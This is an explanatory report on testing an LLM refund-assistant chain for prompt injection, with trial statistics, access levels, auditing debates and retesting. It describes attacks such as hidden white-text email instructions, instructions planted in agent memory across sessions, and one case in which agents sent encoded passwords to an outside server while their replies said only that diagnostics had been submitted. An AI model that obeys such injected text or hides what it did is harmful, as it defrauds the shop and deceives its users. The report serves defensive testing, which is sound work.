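The researchers ran 270 cases once on each of seven models, for 1,890 runs. The harmful result occurred in 64.7% of runs. In 50.2% of runs, it occurred by the planned route, through a file carried from the first session to the second. Attacks that planted false information, as in the courier example, succeeded by this route most often, in 61.0% of runs, compared with 49.5% for attacks that planted instructions.

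In 53.0% of all runs, the agent completed the user's task and also did what the attacker wanted. A tester who checked only whether the agent completed the task would have missed these attacks.

These rates probably overstate the risk to the refund chain, because the attacker controlled software in both sessions, while a customer controls only the emails. The study also used another language model to judge the results. Each case was run only once per model, so the study does not measure how much the outcomes vary.

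Time alone may not remove a planted instruction. *When Malicious Instructions Persist* (2026) stored instructions in agents' memories and then ran several harmless sessions before triggering them. The success rate fell in some scenarios but did not generally decline across agents and scenarios.

Clearing the memory after every trial keeps the trials independent but deletes the notes that a delayed attack needs. If the tester leaves the memory alone, delayed attacks can work, but one trial can influence the next. The tester can instead run sessions in pairs, planting an attack in the first, trying to trigger it in the second, and clearing the memory only after each pair. If each session costs $0.40 and takes 90 seconds, 2,660 pairs would cost about $2,130 and take 133 hours, even with no other emails in between.

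Finding the source of a delayed attack requires records from both sessions. *AgentTracer* (2026) describes a method that searches earlier logs for the tool call that created or changed a suspicious file or note. The method identified the injection point in more than 85% of 45 cross-session cases. It works less well when the logs omit the agent's reasoning, and a tester with no logs cannot use it.

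### How much research covers chains

Multi-step attacks are well documented. *The Promptware Kill Chain* (2026) reviews 36 studies and real incidents and finds at least 21 attacks with four or more stages, such as gaining access, persisting in memory and spreading to other systems. *Blocking at the Boundary* (2026) tested staged attacks on two commercial coding agents, Claude Code and Codex. The attacks travelled through files, memory and work delegated to sub-agents before reaching a consequential action. In one scenario, the agent's legitimate job was to check refunds against orders and payments.

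Much less evidence exists on how often such attacks succeed. In *A Survey on Agentic Security*, Shahriar, Rahman and colleagues (2025) reviewed 274 papers and found that benchmarks largely neglect communication between agents. In *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, Chu (2026) covered 116 papers published up to April 2026 and found no benchmark for attacks that build up across sessions. The October benchmark by Liao and colleagues begins to fill that gap but tests one agent at a time rather than a chain.

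The shop could not look up a reliable hand-off rate for its own chain. In Wang's two-agent tests, the share of markers that remained in the summary ranged from 0% to 100%, depending on the model. Even if the shop used one of the same models, its reader agent would have different instructions and would summarise emails rather than web pages.

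## What access beyond the interface adds

A tester with access to the chain's logs could measure how often the shop's reader passes on an attacker's instruction. The shop could not learn this from any published figure. Other limits of black-box testing can be eased with different kinds of access.

### What each kind of access makes possible

The shop can most easily share the system instructions and the list of tools. With them, the tester knows from the start that a refund tool exists and what information it needs. The tester can also tell real leaked instructions from invented ones, and can check for false positives by writing honest emails that fall just inside the refund policy. But the success rate of a given attack stays the same, so the tester still has to run as many trials of each one.

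With logs and guardrail verdicts, a tester can see where each failed attack stopped and needs fewer trials. The white-text instruction gets past the input guardrail, the reader and the planner and causes the payments agent to request a refund in 0.375% of trials (0.30 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.05). The output guardrail then blocks 70% of those requests. A tester who can see blocked requests needs 798 trials for a 95% chance of seeing at least one request, while a tester who sees only completed refunds needs about 2,660 for the same chance of seeing a refund.

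Controlling the temperature and seed helps a developer replay a successful attack and find its cause. Some suppliers also return the probabilities of the most likely tokens. In the two-option case, compliance has a probability of 1.8% at temperature 1. A tester could read that figure from a single run, instead of needing about 165 trials for a 95% chance of seeing at least one compliant answer. This works only when the outcome depends on one token, and a refund request usually depends on several.

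A tester with the source code can check the limits on the refund function and call it directly with an amount the model has never requested.

With the weights, a tester can compute gradients, which show how small changes to the input would affect the model's output. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) explains that gradients make the search for successful attacks more efficient. They also lead to attacks that people would be unlikely to think of, such as strings that look like gibberish. A tester can also train the model further on a few examples to find out whether it has harmful abilities that earlier training only suppressed. These methods still don't give the tester a complete list of the emails that would cause a wrongful refund.

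The shop rents its model and cannot share the weights, but its tester might still benefit from access to the weights of an open model. Casper and colleagues note that researchers used open models to develop several of the most effective attacks on closed models such as GPT-4.

### Testing the refund chain one stage at a time

If the shop gives the tester logs and a copy of the chain in which each stage accepts input directly, the tester can give the planner a summary containing the attacker's instruction without waiting for the reader stage to produce one. A stage fails the test if it lets the attack continue.

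| Stage | What counts as a failure | Failure rate | Trials for a 95% chance of seeing one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input guardrail | Passes the email as safe | 30% | 9 |
| Reader | Keeps the instruction in its summary | 50% | 5 |
| Planner | Keeps the instruction in its task | 50% | 5 |
| Payments agent | Requests the refund | 5% | 59 |
| Output guardrail | Passes the request as safe | 30% | 9 |

Testing the stages separately takes 87 trials in total, compared with about 2,660 end to end. The difference is large because an end-to-end test succeeds only when all five failures happen in the same trial. Even if each stage trial cost as much as a full run, the 87 trials would cost about $35 instead of $1,065.

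With five independent chances of exactly 95%, the chance of seeing all five stages fail would be 77%. Rounding each number of trials up to a whole number raises this to about 82%. For a 95% chance of seeing all five fail, the tester needs 13, 7, 7, 90 and 13 trials, or 130 in total.

Seeing each stage fail once shows that a route to a refund may exist, but gives only a rough idea of how often an attack would succeed. To estimate that rate, the tester could run 100 trials of each of the five stages and multiply the failure rates. If the stages are independent, these 500 trials estimate the end-to-end rate slightly more precisely than 2,660 full runs, which would produce only about three refunds.

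The stages may not be independent. Suppose the emails that get past the input guardrail are mostly subtle ones, and the reader keeps a subtle instruction only 10% of the time. A tester who gave the reader typical attack emails would measure a 50% rate for that stage and overestimate the success rate of the whole chain by a factor of five. The tester would instead underestimate it if the reader kept instructions from the emails that pass the guardrail more often than from typical ones.

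Test inputs written by hand can also be unrealistic. For example, a blunt order to pay £40 may look nothing like the tasks that the planner writes. Such differences can matter a great deal, as they did for DeepSeek Chat in Wang's tests of hand-offs.

The tester can reduce both problems by working forwards through the chain. They send emails to the input guardrail until several get through, give those emails to the reader, and save for the planner the summaries that still contain the instruction. Each stage then receives text that the previous stage produced, so its measured failure rate reflects the effect of earlier stages. However, later stages have less realistic text to test with. After 59 trials, the payments agent will have produced only about three refund requests for the output guardrail to check. If the tester sends the same three requests repeatedly, the results may not apply to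 other requests.

### Assuming that the model is hostile

Stage tests measure how a model behaves, so the shop has to repeat them when the supplier changes the model. A tester can avoid repeating the tests by assuming the attacker controls everything the model writes and checking what the rest of the system would allow.

In the refund chain, the tester replaces the payments agent with a short program that sends whatever requests the tester chooses. The program might ask for:

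- a refund larger than the order, or a second refund on the same order
- a refund on another customer's order
- a refund above £50 without the approval of a member of staff
- a reply to one customer that contains another customer's address

The first two items test permissions, the third tests approvals, and the fourth tests a data-flow rule, which limits where information may go. Fixed code treats the same request the same way each time, so one trial of each is usually enough. The results remain valid when the supplier updates the model, as long as the shop's code stays the same.

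A member of staff decides whether to approve a request, so the tester should check that the approval screen shows the order and the delivery record as well as the planner's summary. If it shows only the summary, the member of staff may read "£40 refund due" and approve the attacker's request.

These tests leave an important gap, because a £40 refund on a real £40 order passes every check on the list even if the customer is owed nothing. The shop's code could require a delivery record showing that the parcel was lost, but no record shows whether a vase arrived broken. Someone or something has to judge that claim, and if a model does, the shop still has to run repeated trials.

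Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues designed an architecture called CaMeL around the assumption that text from outside may be hostile. They describe it in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025). CaMeL divides the work as follows:

1. One model reads only the trusted request and writes a short program that lists the steps to take.
2. A second model reads untrusted text, such as an email, and extracts the values that the program needs. It cannot call tools.
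3. An interpreter, which is ordinary code, runs the program and keeps track of where each value came from.
4. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks whether the security policy allows those values to be used in that way.

If the refund assistant worked like this, the trusted request would be the shop's instruction to assess a claim. The white text could change what the second model extracts as the reason for the claim. It could not add a refund to the program, or change the amount if the policy required it to come from the order database.

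On the public benchmark AgentDojo, CaMeL completed 77% of tasks with its security guarantee, while an undefended system completed 84%. Planning everything in advance is difficult when the right steps depend on what an email says. Developers also have to write and maintain the policies. The guarantee covers only actions and the flow of data, so an email can still lead the system to write a misleading summary.

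### Automated tests that use inside access

Access to code also helps testers decide which attacks to try. Lv, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AGENTLENS*, present a tool from November 2026 that needs an agent's source code, configuration, prompts, tool definitions, permissions and guardrails. It also needs a running copy of the agent with its defences in place. AgentLens works in four steps:

1. It maps the agent's components and the connections between them, and marks suspected weaknesses and the guardrails that apply.
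2. It looks for paths from places where outside text enters to sensitive operations, such as running a command.
3. For each path, a language model writes an attack that takes the guardrails into account and places it in a realistic conversation of up to five turns.
4. It runs the conversation and checks for a real violation, such as a change to a file that should be out of reach. Security experts then review the findings.

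AgentLens found 70 paths and confirmed 44 vulnerabilities in five widely used coding agents, taking about 40 minutes per agent. Twelve of the vulnerabilities now have CVE numbers, the standard public identifiers for security flaws.

The researchers compared AgentLens with AgentFuzz, which attacks a running agent with single prompts, and Agent Audit, which analyses the code without running it. They tested all three on Langflow, a program for building agents, and Aider, a coding agent.

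| Target | AgentLens | AgentFuzz | Agent Audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Langflow | 11 | 3 | 0 |
| Aider | 8 | 0 | 3 |

All three tools use the target's code, so these results do not show how much the code adds to a black-box test. They do suggest that code analysis works better when combined with multi-turn attacks on a running system. A further experiment on Aider gives slightly more evidence about the value of access. AgentLens found fewer vulnerabilities without information about the guardrails, partly because Aider's filters stopped some of its attacks.

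One flaw in Aider shows why a tester should check what an approval covers. A project's README file presented an internal network address as documentation. Aider asked the user to confirm before fetching it, but neither the confirmation step nor the fetching code checked whether the address was internal, so a user could approve a request that Aider should have refused.

Nobody knows how many flaws AgentLens missed in the five agents. On a separate set of 20 known vulnerabilities in OpenClaw, an open-source personal agent, it found 15. Claude Opus 4.6, the model AgentLens runs on, found at most two on its own. The model may have seen public reports of these vulnerabilities during training, but its poor result without AgentLens suggests that memorization explains little of the tool's success.

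*ASEval* (Ma, Du and colleagues, 2026) requires less access. It attacks an agent only through normal channels, but its judge reads the complete record of each run, including the reasoning and tool calls. The paper calls this a black-box setting. Under NIST's definitions it is closer to grey-box testing, because an outsider would not have that record. The test software also intercepts some tool calls and replaces the results with attack text.

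To generate tests, language models first write harmless multi-turn tasks and the files each task needs. Another model then adds an attack. Some attacks use existing injection techniques. The others exploit how agents work by spreading a harmful goal over several turns, planting instructions in files or memory, or hiding a dangerous step in a routine job. The researchers ran each of the resulting 1,512 attack cases three times on OpenClaw with each of eleven models.

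| Share of cases in which the attack succeeded | Existing techniques | ASEval's own techniques |
|---|---|---|
| In at least one of three runs | 22.9% | 47.4% |
| In all three runs | 8.9% | 21.8% |

The baseline is an older set of attacks within the same test system, so the comparison measures the difference between the attacks, not the benefit of reading the full record. In one case that illustrates this benefit, the user's messages introduced parts of a script over several turns and then asked the agent to run it. Ten of the eleven agents did so. The reply said only that diagnostics had been submitted, but the tool calls had sent encoded passwords to an outside server. A judge who read only the reply would have recorded a failed attack.

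In 193 of 200 runs, the judge, Claude Opus 4.5, agreed with a human on whether the attack had succeeded. The published figures imply that it wrongly flagged 5 of the 150 runs in which the attack had failed, or 3.3%. If such errors were independent, about 10% of harmless cases would be flagged at least once in three runs. GPT-5.4's rate with the existing techniques was only 4.2%, so the judge must have made fewer errors on that model, but false alarms could still account for much of that 4.2%. Claude Opus 4.5 also wrote the attacks and some of the tasks, which may have introduced biases that a sample of 200 runs would not reveal.

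### The debate over auditors' access

Researchers disagree about how much access an outside auditor needs. Casper and colleagues argued for more in January 2024, when, as far as the public knew, outside auditors of leading models had little beyond black-box access. They argue that a black-box auditor has to guess which inputs matter because there are so many possible ones. With a finite number of queries, the auditor can prove that a failure exists but cannot rule one out. The auditor also cannot study a filter separately from the model behind it. A developer who knows the test questions can train the model to pass them without fixing the underlying problem. When an audit does find a flaw, the auditor learns little about its cause.

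"Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits" concludes that an audit report should state what access the auditors had, and that more demanding audits require more access. Besides white-box access, the paper recommends "outside-the-box" access, which includes documentation, training data and the results of the developer's own tests. To protect trade secrets, auditors could work on the developer's premises or run their analyses through an interface that does not let them copy the weights.

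Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, argue for black-box testing. Querying the finished system provides direct evidence of how it behaves. Inspecting the training data or the training procedure alone cannot establish this, because the same data or procedure can produce models that behave differently. They compare black-box testing to crash-testing a car, and testing with access to the weights to crash-testing the car and also inspecting every component. The same black-box test can also work on different systems, and it does not require the developer to reveal trade secrets.

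Black-box results may not match how a system behaves in practice, because a model may recognise a test and a supplier may replace the model the following week. Cen and Alur therefore go too far when they write that such results are "guaranteed to be faithful" to that behaviour. But they are right that inside access can lead a tester to examine something different from what outsiders encounter. All 87 stage trials could go as expected on the shop's test copy while the input guardrail was switched off in the live system. The tester can check by sending the white-text email to the live shop. If the guardrail is working and its verdicts are independent, three emails give a 97% chance of at least one stock reply.

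The two positions partly agree. Cen and Alur regard black-box access as the minimum for an audit but accept that it is not always sufficient, for example when an auditor has to judge a developer's intentions. Casper and colleagues also consider queries useful. It makes sense for the shop to run most trials on a copy of the assistant that gives testers inside access, and then a smaller number on the live assistant.

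### Assessors inside Anthropic and OpenAI

In autumn 2026, two leading developers began to give outside assessors more access. These assessors study the developers' models and safety practices, not the applications customers build. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model come too late for some risks. Its example is an attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a model-sharing platform. The attack arose from a problem much earlier in development. The paper adds that many risks depend on a company's procedures as well as on the model.

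Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 15, 2026) announced "employee-like access" for a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced models. A Ukrainian news report, Сизов's *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (2026), gives the terms. Six METR researchers have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic cannot veto what they publish, but it can require them to remove information in a few categories agreed in advance, such as customer data. METR may say publicly whether it considers a removal justified.

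A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Their assignments are more limited. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will spend four months investigating whether models try to undermine their own training or oversight. Transluce's staff will spend six weeks reviewing how well OpenAI's internal tests detect behaviour such as deception, according to its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

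Critics say this falls short of the "employee-like access" that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September. In MPR News' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, points out that no assessor can read the company's internal Slack messages and that only two of the four seem to be allowed to talk to employees. Apollo's team can speak freely only with employees OpenAI has approved in advance. OpenAI responds that no standards for such assessments exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements over time. Apollo has the right to publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work, so readers should be able to learn what access its findings were based on.

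## Reporting a finding and retesting a fix

A conventional security report gives steps for reproducing the flaw, but for the refund assistant, steps alone can mislead. Suppose the white-text email gets a refund in 3 of 665 trials against the single assistant with its two guardrails. A developer who follows the steps once will almost certainly see no refund, and may close the report as a false alarm. The report therefore has to give the attack's success rate, with enough detail for someone else to measure it again.

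### What a finding should record

OWASP's *AI security testing*, a guide from a nonprofit best known for its work on web security, asks testers to report how often an attack reproduces as well as how to reproduce it. For the white-text email, the finding might read:

> One email with a hidden instruction obtained a £40 refund in 3 of 665 trials (0.45%; 95% confidence interval 0.09% to 1.3%). We sent it to the live assistant between November 9 and 20, 2026, each time from a new account with a new order. The shop normally accepts three emails per customer per day and suspends an account after three flagged emails, but it lifted both limits for us. We counted a trial as a success only when the money reached our bank account. The shop gave us the model name and the versions of the instructions and guardrails, listed below, but no access to logs.

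Three successes give only a rough estimate of the rate, as the confidence interval shows. If the true rate were 0.09%, the lower end of the interval, a test of this size would have only a 2.5% chance of producing three or more refunds. The chance of three or fewer would also be 2.5% if the rate were 1.3%, the upper end. A thousand such emails might yield one refund or thirteen. The interval accounts only for chance, so a judge's mistakes would add to the uncertainty.

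A percentage reported without the count can hide how few cases were tested. NVISO's *An introduction to automated LLM red teaming* describes a test of a deliberately vulnerable chatbot in which an automatic grader passed 93.33% of cases. A manual review found one more successful attack, lowering the pass rate to 86.66%. These percentages imply only 15 cases, with 2 successful attacks after the review. When the tester added a method that revises failed attacks, the pass rate fell to 73.3%, or 4 successful attacks. The post treats this as an improvement in the attack, but chance could easily produce a difference of two successful attacks.

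The report should also explain how the tester decided when to stop. If the tester had stopped at the first refund and divided one by the number of trials, the reported rate would have been 2.4% on average, more than five times the true rate of 0.45%. Setting the number of trials in advance avoids this error.

A black-box tester often cannot see which model or guardrail version is running. The dates then matter more, because the shop can use them to look up what it had deployed. The number of runs matters for ordinary test scores too. In *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation*, Sediqin, Dalmia and colleagues (2026) ran agents five times on each of 108 professional tasks. Depending on the agent, the result changed between pass, partial pass and fail across runs on 18% to 46% of tasks.

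### Why a low rate can still be serious

How serious a 0.45% success rate is depends on the shop. If every email requires a new account and a real order, the attack may cost more than it earns. If emails are free and unlimited, 1,000 attempts have a 99% chance of producing at least one refund.

The harm from one success matters as much as the number of attempts. Suppose a different email has a 0.45% chance of making the assistant reveal the shop's entire customer list, which would cost the shop £500,000. The average loss per attempt is £2,250, compared with £2.50 for an email that obtains a £5 voucher half the time. The shop can also cancel a voucher and block the sender, but it cannot take back a leaked list.

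OWASP advises testers not to dismiss a high-impact outcome just because they rarely saw it, and to assume that attackers know the attack. A shop may reasonably accept more risk if an alert would let its staff intervene in time. That could work for refunds held for a day before payment, but an alert about a leaked list comes too late.

Bug bounty programmes, which pay outsiders for reporting flaws, may nevertheless set a minimum success rate. OpenAI (2026) launched a public Safety Bug Bounty in March that covers attacks in which someone else's text hijacks a user's agent, provided the attack is reproducible at least 50% of the time. The white-text email would not qualify even against the assistant without guardrails, where it works 5% of the time.

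Such a threshold makes reports easier to check. An attack that works half the time has a 97% chance of succeeding at least once in five attempts, so staff can confirm it in minutes. They also have more reports to check, since the bounty platform HackerOne recorded a 540% rise in valid reports of prompt injection in 2025, according to NVISO. But the threshold reflects how easy an attack is to confirm more than how severe it is, and a small test may not show whether an attack meets it. An attack with a true success rate of 40% has a 37% chance of succeeding in at least five of ten attempts.

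The programme excludes ordinary jailbreaks, which OpenAI covers in separate private campaigns. For some other harmful actions by agents, it asks for evidence of plausible and material harm and sets no rate. OpenAI's *GPT-5 Bio Bug Bounty Program* (2025) instead offered $25,000 for the first single prompt that got the model to answer all ten of its biology and chemistry safety questions. Such a prompt also has to be reliable, because one that works 90% of the time on each question has only a 35% chance of getting all ten answers with one attempt at each.

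### What a retest supports

After the developers change something, the tester sends the email again repeatedly. If the attack fails in 59 out of 59 trials, success rates above about 5% are implausible at 95% confidence, and 299 failures in a row lower that limit to about 1%. Both limits are higher than the rate the tester measured before the fix.

| Clean trials after the fix | Highest plausible success rate | Chance of this result if the fix did nothing |
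|---|---|---|
| 59 | 5.0% | 77% |
| 299 | 1.0% | 26% |
| 665 | 0.45% | 5% |
| 2,000 | 0.15% | 0.01% |

The last column assumes that the original rate was 0.45%, but the tester only estimated it from three refunds. Suppose the fix changed nothing and each test had 665 trials. If three refunds occurred in total, the chance that all three fell in the first test would be one in eight. The tester needs about 1,140 trials without a refund after the fix to bring that chance below 5%.

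A retest with inside access can take far fewer trials. If the developers improved the input guardrail, the tester can send the email straight to it. If the guardrail catches the email in all of 59 trials, a miss rate above 5% is implausible. If the model still obeys the email 5% of the time, the output guardrail still misses 30% of the resulting outputs, and the stages are independent, the email's overall success rate is at most about 0.075%. A black-box retest would need about 4,000 trials, all with the attack failing, to support the same limit.

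### Why the retest needs new wordings

If the developers respond by adding the hidden sentence to a list of blocked phrases, the original email will fail every time the tester resends it, and the fix will appear to work. But the same request in different words will succeed as often as before, because the developers have not changed how the model treats instructions in an email.

The tester should therefore write new versions of the attack after the fix and keep them from the developers until the retest is over. OWASP suggests replacing words with synonyms, encoding the text or changing its format. If the input guardrail catches all 59 of 59 new versions, it probably misses fewer than 5% of versions like these. This estimate does not cover an attacker who invents a different kind of disguise or searches for the few versions that get through.

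The *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability* (2026), voluntary guidance from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), warns that changing an application's instructions to stop one failure may introduce others, and recommends running the full set of tests again. For the shop, the full set includes the emails from honest customers.

If the developers instead change ordinary code so that a staff member must approve every refund, the wording of the email matters much less, although it might still help persuade them to approve it.

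### How results expire

IMDA describes testing before launch as a snapshot. It recommends repeating the tests at regular intervals and after a significant change to the model, instructions, architecture or connected systems. The shop can retest after a change only if it knows about the change.

Several studies have looked for changes that suppliers did not announce. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) spent more than four months monitoring 189 endpoints, the addresses at which suppliers offer models to other programs. Every hour, they sent each endpoint the letter "x" and recorded the probabilities of the most likely first tokens of the reply. They found 37 suspected changes at 29 endpoints from 7 of the 10 suppliers.

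This works out at 0.86 changes per endpoint per year. If changes occurred at random at that rate, there would be about a 19% chance that an endpoint had changed since a test three months earlier. The observed rate ranged from 2.2 a year at Fireworks to zero at OpenAI. OpenAI's 19 endpoints were observed for a combined 6.9 years, which is compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.43 a year.

The method cannot distinguish a new model from new hardware or software, and some of the changes may have had no effect on security. In one case, probably only the way text was split into tokens had changed. When the researchers asked about suspected changes, Lambda and Nebius declined to give details, though Nebius said it makes changes regularly. xAI and Fireworks did not reply.

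Most suppliers do not reveal token probabilities, but the method in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) needs only the model's replies. The researchers searched for short inputs on which a model's two highest-scoring first tokens were nearly tied, so repeated requests at temperature zero gave different answers. Even a slight change to the model tends to break such a tie and make one answer dominate. Over 23 days, they detected lasting changes at 8 of 53 mostly inexpensive endpoints. One of these changes matched a public notice from Together AI, which had redirected requests for a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model to a different model with 14 billion parameters.

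The paper also describes two kinds of change that a customer might not notice. In 2025, faults in Anthropic's serving systems degraded some of Claude's answers for weeks, affecting 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 at the peak. That year, xAI's Grok also ran with altered instructions three times on the social network X, which xAI blamed on rogue employees or a faulty update.

Resellers add another uncertainty. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Real Money, Fake Models*, examined services that resell access to well-known models without documenting where the answers come from. They found 17 such services in the code of 187 research papers. They tested 24 endpoints at three of the services with a fingerprinting method, which identifies a model from its answers to chosen questions. Eleven endpoints failed, and three more deviated substantially from the official model. A failed fingerprint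 test is evidence, but not proof, that a service substituted a different model.

The differences were large enough to make a security test unreliable. Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 83.82% of a set of medical questions correctly through Google's own service and about 37% through the resellers. In safety tests, some resold models seemed less harmful than the official version, while others scored nearly twice as high for harmfulness as the official version. An attack success rate measured through a reseller might not apply to the model named in the report.

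A supplier could also replace the model for only some requests, which *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) calls dilution. *API-TAIL* (2026) explains that this is hard to detect because honest suppliers also change a model's output through undocumented settings. Suppose the shop's supplier sends 10% of requests to a cheaper model that obeys the white-text email half the time. The attack's success rate with the guardrails in place would rise from 0.45% to 0.86%. If the supplier diverted only 1% of requests, there would be a 55% chance that none of 59 trials reached the cheaper model.

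Repeating the refund attack is a poor way to notice such changes. The tester would need about 5,200 trials before the change and as many after it to have an 80% chance of detecting that the attack's success rate had doubled from 0.45%. Hourly checks with the near-tie method are far cheaper, at an estimated $0.52 per endpoint per year. The shop's developers could run these checks alongside the assistant and order a new security test when one detects a change. The checks would not detect changes to the shop's own instructions or guardrails, so the shop has to record those itself.

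### What rules and guides ask for

OWASP's AI Testing Guide sets out 32 test cases for applications, models, data and infrastructure, including separate ones for direct and indirect prompt injection. According to Srivastava's *OWASP AI Testing Guide (AITG)*, version 1.0 appeared in November 2025. The guide helps testers decide what to test, and OWASP's separate advice on reproduction rates helps them report the results.

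OWASP's AI Security Verification Standard is a checklist of 191 requirements at three levels, and it recommends at least the second level for customer-facing systems. One requirement is that agents' credentials change on a defined schedule, which an auditor can check once by looking at the configuration. Resistance to prompt injection fits a yes-or-no checklist less well, because the result depends on the attack and the number of attempts.

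IMDA gives more help with uncertain results, recommending several runs and confidence intervals. It warns that an application that is right 99% of the time can still fail dangerously in the remaining 1%. Developers who change the pass mark after seeing the results should document their evidence for the change. IMDA suggests a minimum of 30 to 50 test prompts for a narrow topic and 100 to 200 for a wider one, which is too few to rule out attacks that rarely succeed. If 50 prompts produce no failures, a failure rate of up to 5.8% is still plausible, and with 200 prompts the limit is 1.5%.

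In the United States, NIST's AI Risk Management Framework is voluntary. NVISO describes it as a structure for governing, mapping, measuring and managing risk. Following it can lead the shop to measure its exposure to prompt injection and decide how to respond, but the shop still has to choose how many trials to run and what rate of successful attacks to accept.

Article 15 of the EU AI Act legally requires high-risk systems to have appropriate levels of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, including resistance to manipulated inputs, but it sets no maximum attack success rate. The duty covers only high-risk systems, such as some of those used in employment, education and critical infrastructure. An assistant that handles refunds for an online shop would probably not count. An amendment in force since July 27, 2026 postponed the start of the duty to December 2, 2027 or August 2, 2028, depending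 on the type of system, as the National Law Review reported that month in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. Older guides, including NVISO's, give the earlier date of August 2026.

### Which sentences the results can justify

None of these documents settles how the tester should word the results. The table gives examples for the refund assistant.

| Justified | Not justified | What is missing |
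|---|---|---|
| "This email obtained a refund in 3 of 665 trials." | "The assistant falls for 0.45% of attacks." | The tester measured one email, and others may work more or less often. |
| "After the fix, the email failed 665 times, so a rate above 0.45% is implausible at 95% confidence." | "The developers have removed the vulnerability." | The email may still work more rarely, and a new wording may work often. |
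| "An outsider can make the assistant pay a refund it should not pay." | "The input guardrail misses 30% of attacks." | The tester saw the combined effect of all the layers. |
| "None of our 40 attack emails revealed another customer's address." | "The assistant cannot reveal another customer's address." | Only an enforced limit, such as code that withholds other customers' records, could support this. |
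| "These results describe the live assistant from November 9 to 20." | "The assistant is secure." | The test covered some attacks, and the system may have changed since. |

Testers can also report what they left out, and OWASP regards such gaps as findings. For the refund assistant, they might write, "We did not test attachments, emails in other languages, or attacks that continue over several days." The shop can then decide whether to pay for those tests or stop accepting attachments.
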